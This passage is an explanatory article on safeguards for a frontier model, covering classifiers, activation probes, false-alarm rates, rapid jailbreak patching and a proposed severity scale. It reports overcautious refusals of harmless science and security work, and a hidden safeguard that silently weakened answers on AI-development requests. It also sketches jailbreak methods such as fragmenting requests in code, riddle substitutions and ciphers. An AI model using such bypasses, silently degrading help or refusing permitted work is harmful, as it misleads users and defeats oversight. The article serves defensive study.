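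The developer adds rules or examples that cover the new attack and retrains the classifier. The guarded model's weights stay the same, so its answers to requests that pass the classifier can't get worse, whereas a steering vector or weight edit could make them worse. The developer still has to check which harmless requests the new classifier blocks, but doesn't have to repeat every test of the model's abilities. Anyone who gets past the classifier can still exploit the hole.

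For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about. It then repeatedly added attacks from automated attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing, describes a benchmark in which the model tries to exploit flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done a good deal of work before a classifier stopped it.

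A developer also has to decide how suspicious a request must be before the classifier blocks it. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and every known harmful request scores at least 60. A threshold of 60 would block them all, but a jailbreak that lowered a request's score from 60 to 40 would get it through. A threshold of 35 would still block that request, but it would also block every harmless request that scores between 35 and 60.

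Anthropic calls this deliberate overblocking a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage from small jailbreaks. In the example, a jailbreak might lower a request's score from 45 to 30, but a request that started at 45 was probably harmless. Anthropic says Amazon's technique is a jailbreak of this kind, and that it unlocks routine defensive work the classifiers blocked only because of the margin.

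Before the release, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards for rewards, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test.

### Reading activations in a deployed model

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the first constitutional classifiers. An attacker could get a harmful question past the request classifier by scattering pieces of it through a long computer program and telling the model to reassemble them. An attacker could also make the answer look harmless. In one example, the user asks for a riddle's solution in which "winter's breath" stands for hydrochloric acid, and a classifier that reads only the answer can't detect the substitution.

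Such disguises also make the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. The difference worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find other disguises that weaken the model less.

Their first improvement was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It made the disguises easier to recognize but used about 50% more computation than the earlier system.

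To reduce the cost, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. The small one checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, so it can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone. It costs about a third as much to run as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic, so together they cost about 43% (1/3 + 1/10) as much as using the large classifier on everything. More efficient models and software reduced the cost further. OpenAI also uses two tiers, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first tier identifies the topic, such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak.

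The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, which uses the activations that the guarded model has already computed. At each token, the probe calculates

z = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations from all the model's layers joined together, and training sets w and b. A higher z means the text is more likely to be harmful. For a model with 27 billion weights, computing z takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

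One strange token could easily cause a false alarm, so the researchers train the probe on the average of z over 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 10, the average is −1.25, which still counts as harmless. Once deployed, the software keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

Training is also difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange can open with a harmless sentence. Ordinary training would push the probe to treat that sentence as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position by exp(z), where z is its averaged score. If the harmless opening scores −3 and the harmful part scores 3, the opening gets about 0.25% of the weight, and training mostly ignores it. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes any position where the probe wrongly predicts harm.

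When the probe's score is above a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

z(final) = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

Suppose the system blocks anything that scores above 0. If the probe gives a question about vaccines a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the weighted sum is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the user gets an answer. Combining the two works well because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe alone raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

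The table compares four versions of the system, all designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers had eight questions on these subjects. A high-risk jailbreak got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computation, compared with the first | High-risk jailbreaks found | Real requests refused |
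|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. Attackers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate they would have found about four, so the difference could partly be luck. The rewards and questions also changed between tests. Experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks against the two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a lot of effort, although nobody in the program had found one that gave detailed answers to all eight questions.

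Even so, this is the strongest evidence that reading activations is practical in a commercial product. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Fable 5 uses the same design for cybersecurity, with a probe that screens all traffic. An attacker with the weights can optimize a prompt against a probe, as Bailey and colleagues did, but a customer who can only send prompts doesn't see the probe's score and usually has to get past the separate classifier too. The probe depends on one model's activations, so the developer has to retrain or at least recheck it whenever that model's weights change.

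### False alarms

A refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 500 refusals a day on a service with a million daily requests. Fable 5's safeguards triggered far more often, in less than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic at the launch. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests. The main reason for the difference is probably that Fable 5's safeguards covered more topics. The system in the earlier tests blocked help with weapons, while Fable 5's classifiers initially blocked most questions about biology and chemistry, along with many cybersecurity tasks.

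Some of the blocked requests were harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the release and got an answer from the weaker model. The same question worked normally within days. Cybersecurity professionals also complained publicly that the safeguards blocked routine defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

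Independent testers measured the problem on sets of hard tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects their results:

- Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions.
- The testers behind Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, reported that it refused about 35% of them.
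- Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

Vals AI also scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The classifiers must therefore have blocked at least 37% of the questions, since Opus 4.8 answered that many correctly after a refusal. Almost none of these exam questions could help anyone do harm. But the tests contain much more advanced science than ordinary traffic does, so most users would have met fewer false alarms.

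Because of the fallback, a user whose coding task triggered a false alarm often still got a working result. On Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard and continued with Opus 4.8. The overall score was 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic later narrowed the filters in an August update, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then answer more questions about symptoms and lab results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model.

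The cybersecurity filters changed with the next version of the model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of this drop comes from a new rule that lets Fable 5.1 find software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them, so the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Anthropic now permits much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to obtain, which fits Anthropic's view that the original technique was minor.

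### Repairing from one example

Anthropic's June repair began with a report of a single technique. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had tested whether a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing very few examples. They argued that because nobody had built a defense that stops every attack, developers should also learn to notice new attacks and respond quickly.

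The researchers used six kinds of jailbreak, including PAIR, requests in cipher, and conversations that gradually lead toward a forbidden topic. The best of their methods had three steps:

1. Take one successful example of each kind of jailbreak.
2. Have a language model summarize how the example works and write 1,000 similar attacks with other harmful goals.
3. Fine-tune a safety classifier on these attacks and on ordinary harmless requests.

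In tests with three models, the new classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on fresh attacks of the kinds it was trained on and by 93.6% on variants it hadn't seen. For example, the training attacks used a Caesar cipher or number codes for letters, while the variant used Morse code. An attack that had worked half the time would then work about 0.2% of the time in its familiar form and 3.2% of the time as a variant.

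Another method had a language model write text patterns that match the attacks, like those in a spam filter. It also reduced successful attacks of the familiar kinds more than 15-fold after one example, but did much worse on the variants. Generating more attacks for training greatly improved the fine-tuned classifier, but generating them with a more capable model helped only modestly.

The fine-tuned classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. However, the harmless requests came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations with inappropriate content already removed, so few would have resembled an attack as closely as PatchBench's harmless neighbors do. Peng and colleagues also suspect that the classifier did well partly because it had trained on requests from the same collection.

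The variants were fixed in advance, so no attacker adjusted them to the new filter. The method also can't stop the first attack, because Peng and colleagues assume that the company recognizes a harmful answer only after the user has received it. That could be too late if the answer contains complete instructions for a biological weapon.

The speed of a response therefore depends heavily on detection. Anthropic studies the customer data it retains, and after the June shutdown it also invited security researchers to submit new jailbreaks through the reporting platform HackerOne. The *System Card* lists rapid response among the protections against biological misuse but doesn't describe the procedure. It is unclear whether Anthropic generated variants of Amazon's technique in the same way when it trained the new classifier.

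### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Classifiers don't change the model they guard. Fable 5 also had a safeguard that could change how the model itself worked, for a purpose unrelated to jailbreaks. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card of June 9, which said Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness when a user asked for help developing frontier language models, such as designing the chips or software for training them. It could do this by methods such as modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small component such as an adapter.

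Unlike Fable 5's other safeguards, this one wouldn't notify the user or switch to another model. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Anthropic used the safeguard to weaken an ability, not to repair a hole, because it was worried about speeding up other companies' development of powerful AI, possibly without adequate protections. Technically, though, the safeguard resembles conditional steering, and it is a rare announced use of such methods in a commercial model.

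Little is public about how well the safeguard worked. The revised *System Card* reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, with apparent distress in the model's behavior. The version Anthropic launched didn't increase this apparent distress. The company published no comparison of steering with the other methods, so the case shows that a developer considered these methods usable in production, but not that they make good patches.

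Researchers and developers protested within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the policy expert Dean Ball, who called the safeguard "secret sabotage". On June 10 Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible, and it published a revised system card the next day. Requests about frontier AI development now go openly to an Opus model, as cybersecurity requests do. The company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers.

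The objection was partly about honesty. Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave and is separate from the classifiers' rules, says Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that the hidden safeguard worked against this even though the model's training hadn't changed. A company could use the same methods to make a model less honest on a sensitive subject, or with one group of users, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect. Forethought proposes that companies promise not to make such changes secretly, and publish standards for the whole system as well as for the model.

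Hiding a block can help defend a model, because an attacker who sees a block knows the prompt has failed and can use that to improve it. But a false alarm is worse when it is hidden, because an honest user may rely on a weakened answer without knowing a better one was available. A steering patch that produces an open refusal avoids most of this problem.

### Deciding how fast to act

The dispute over Amazon's report also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's current proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria. The last column of the table applies them to Amazon's technique, based on Anthropic's description of it. These ratings are illustrative, not official.

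| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do much more than existing tools allow | Low, since weaker models produced the same results |
| Breadth | One technique works for many different attacks | Low, since it unlocked a narrow behavior |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into a real attack takes little skill and few tries | Uncertain, since prompting was easy but the vulnerabilities were minor |
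| Discoverability | Other people can easily find or obtain the technique | Probably high, since it was close to an ordinary request |

The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the last two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. Anthropic wants to use the scores to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

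The proposal doesn't yet include deadlines for less severe cases or a method for combining the four scores. It also wouldn't have settled the June dispute by itself, because officials who believed the technique unlocked all of Mythos 5's hacking abilities would have scored it high on capability gain and breadth. But the proposal would have directed both sides to testable questions, such as whether a weaker model could do the same thing.

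A score can also change even if the model and the jailbreak stay the same. Discoverability rises when someone publishes the technique. Capability gain falls as other widely available models catch up, so a hole that needs an emergency patch one month may matter much less a year later.
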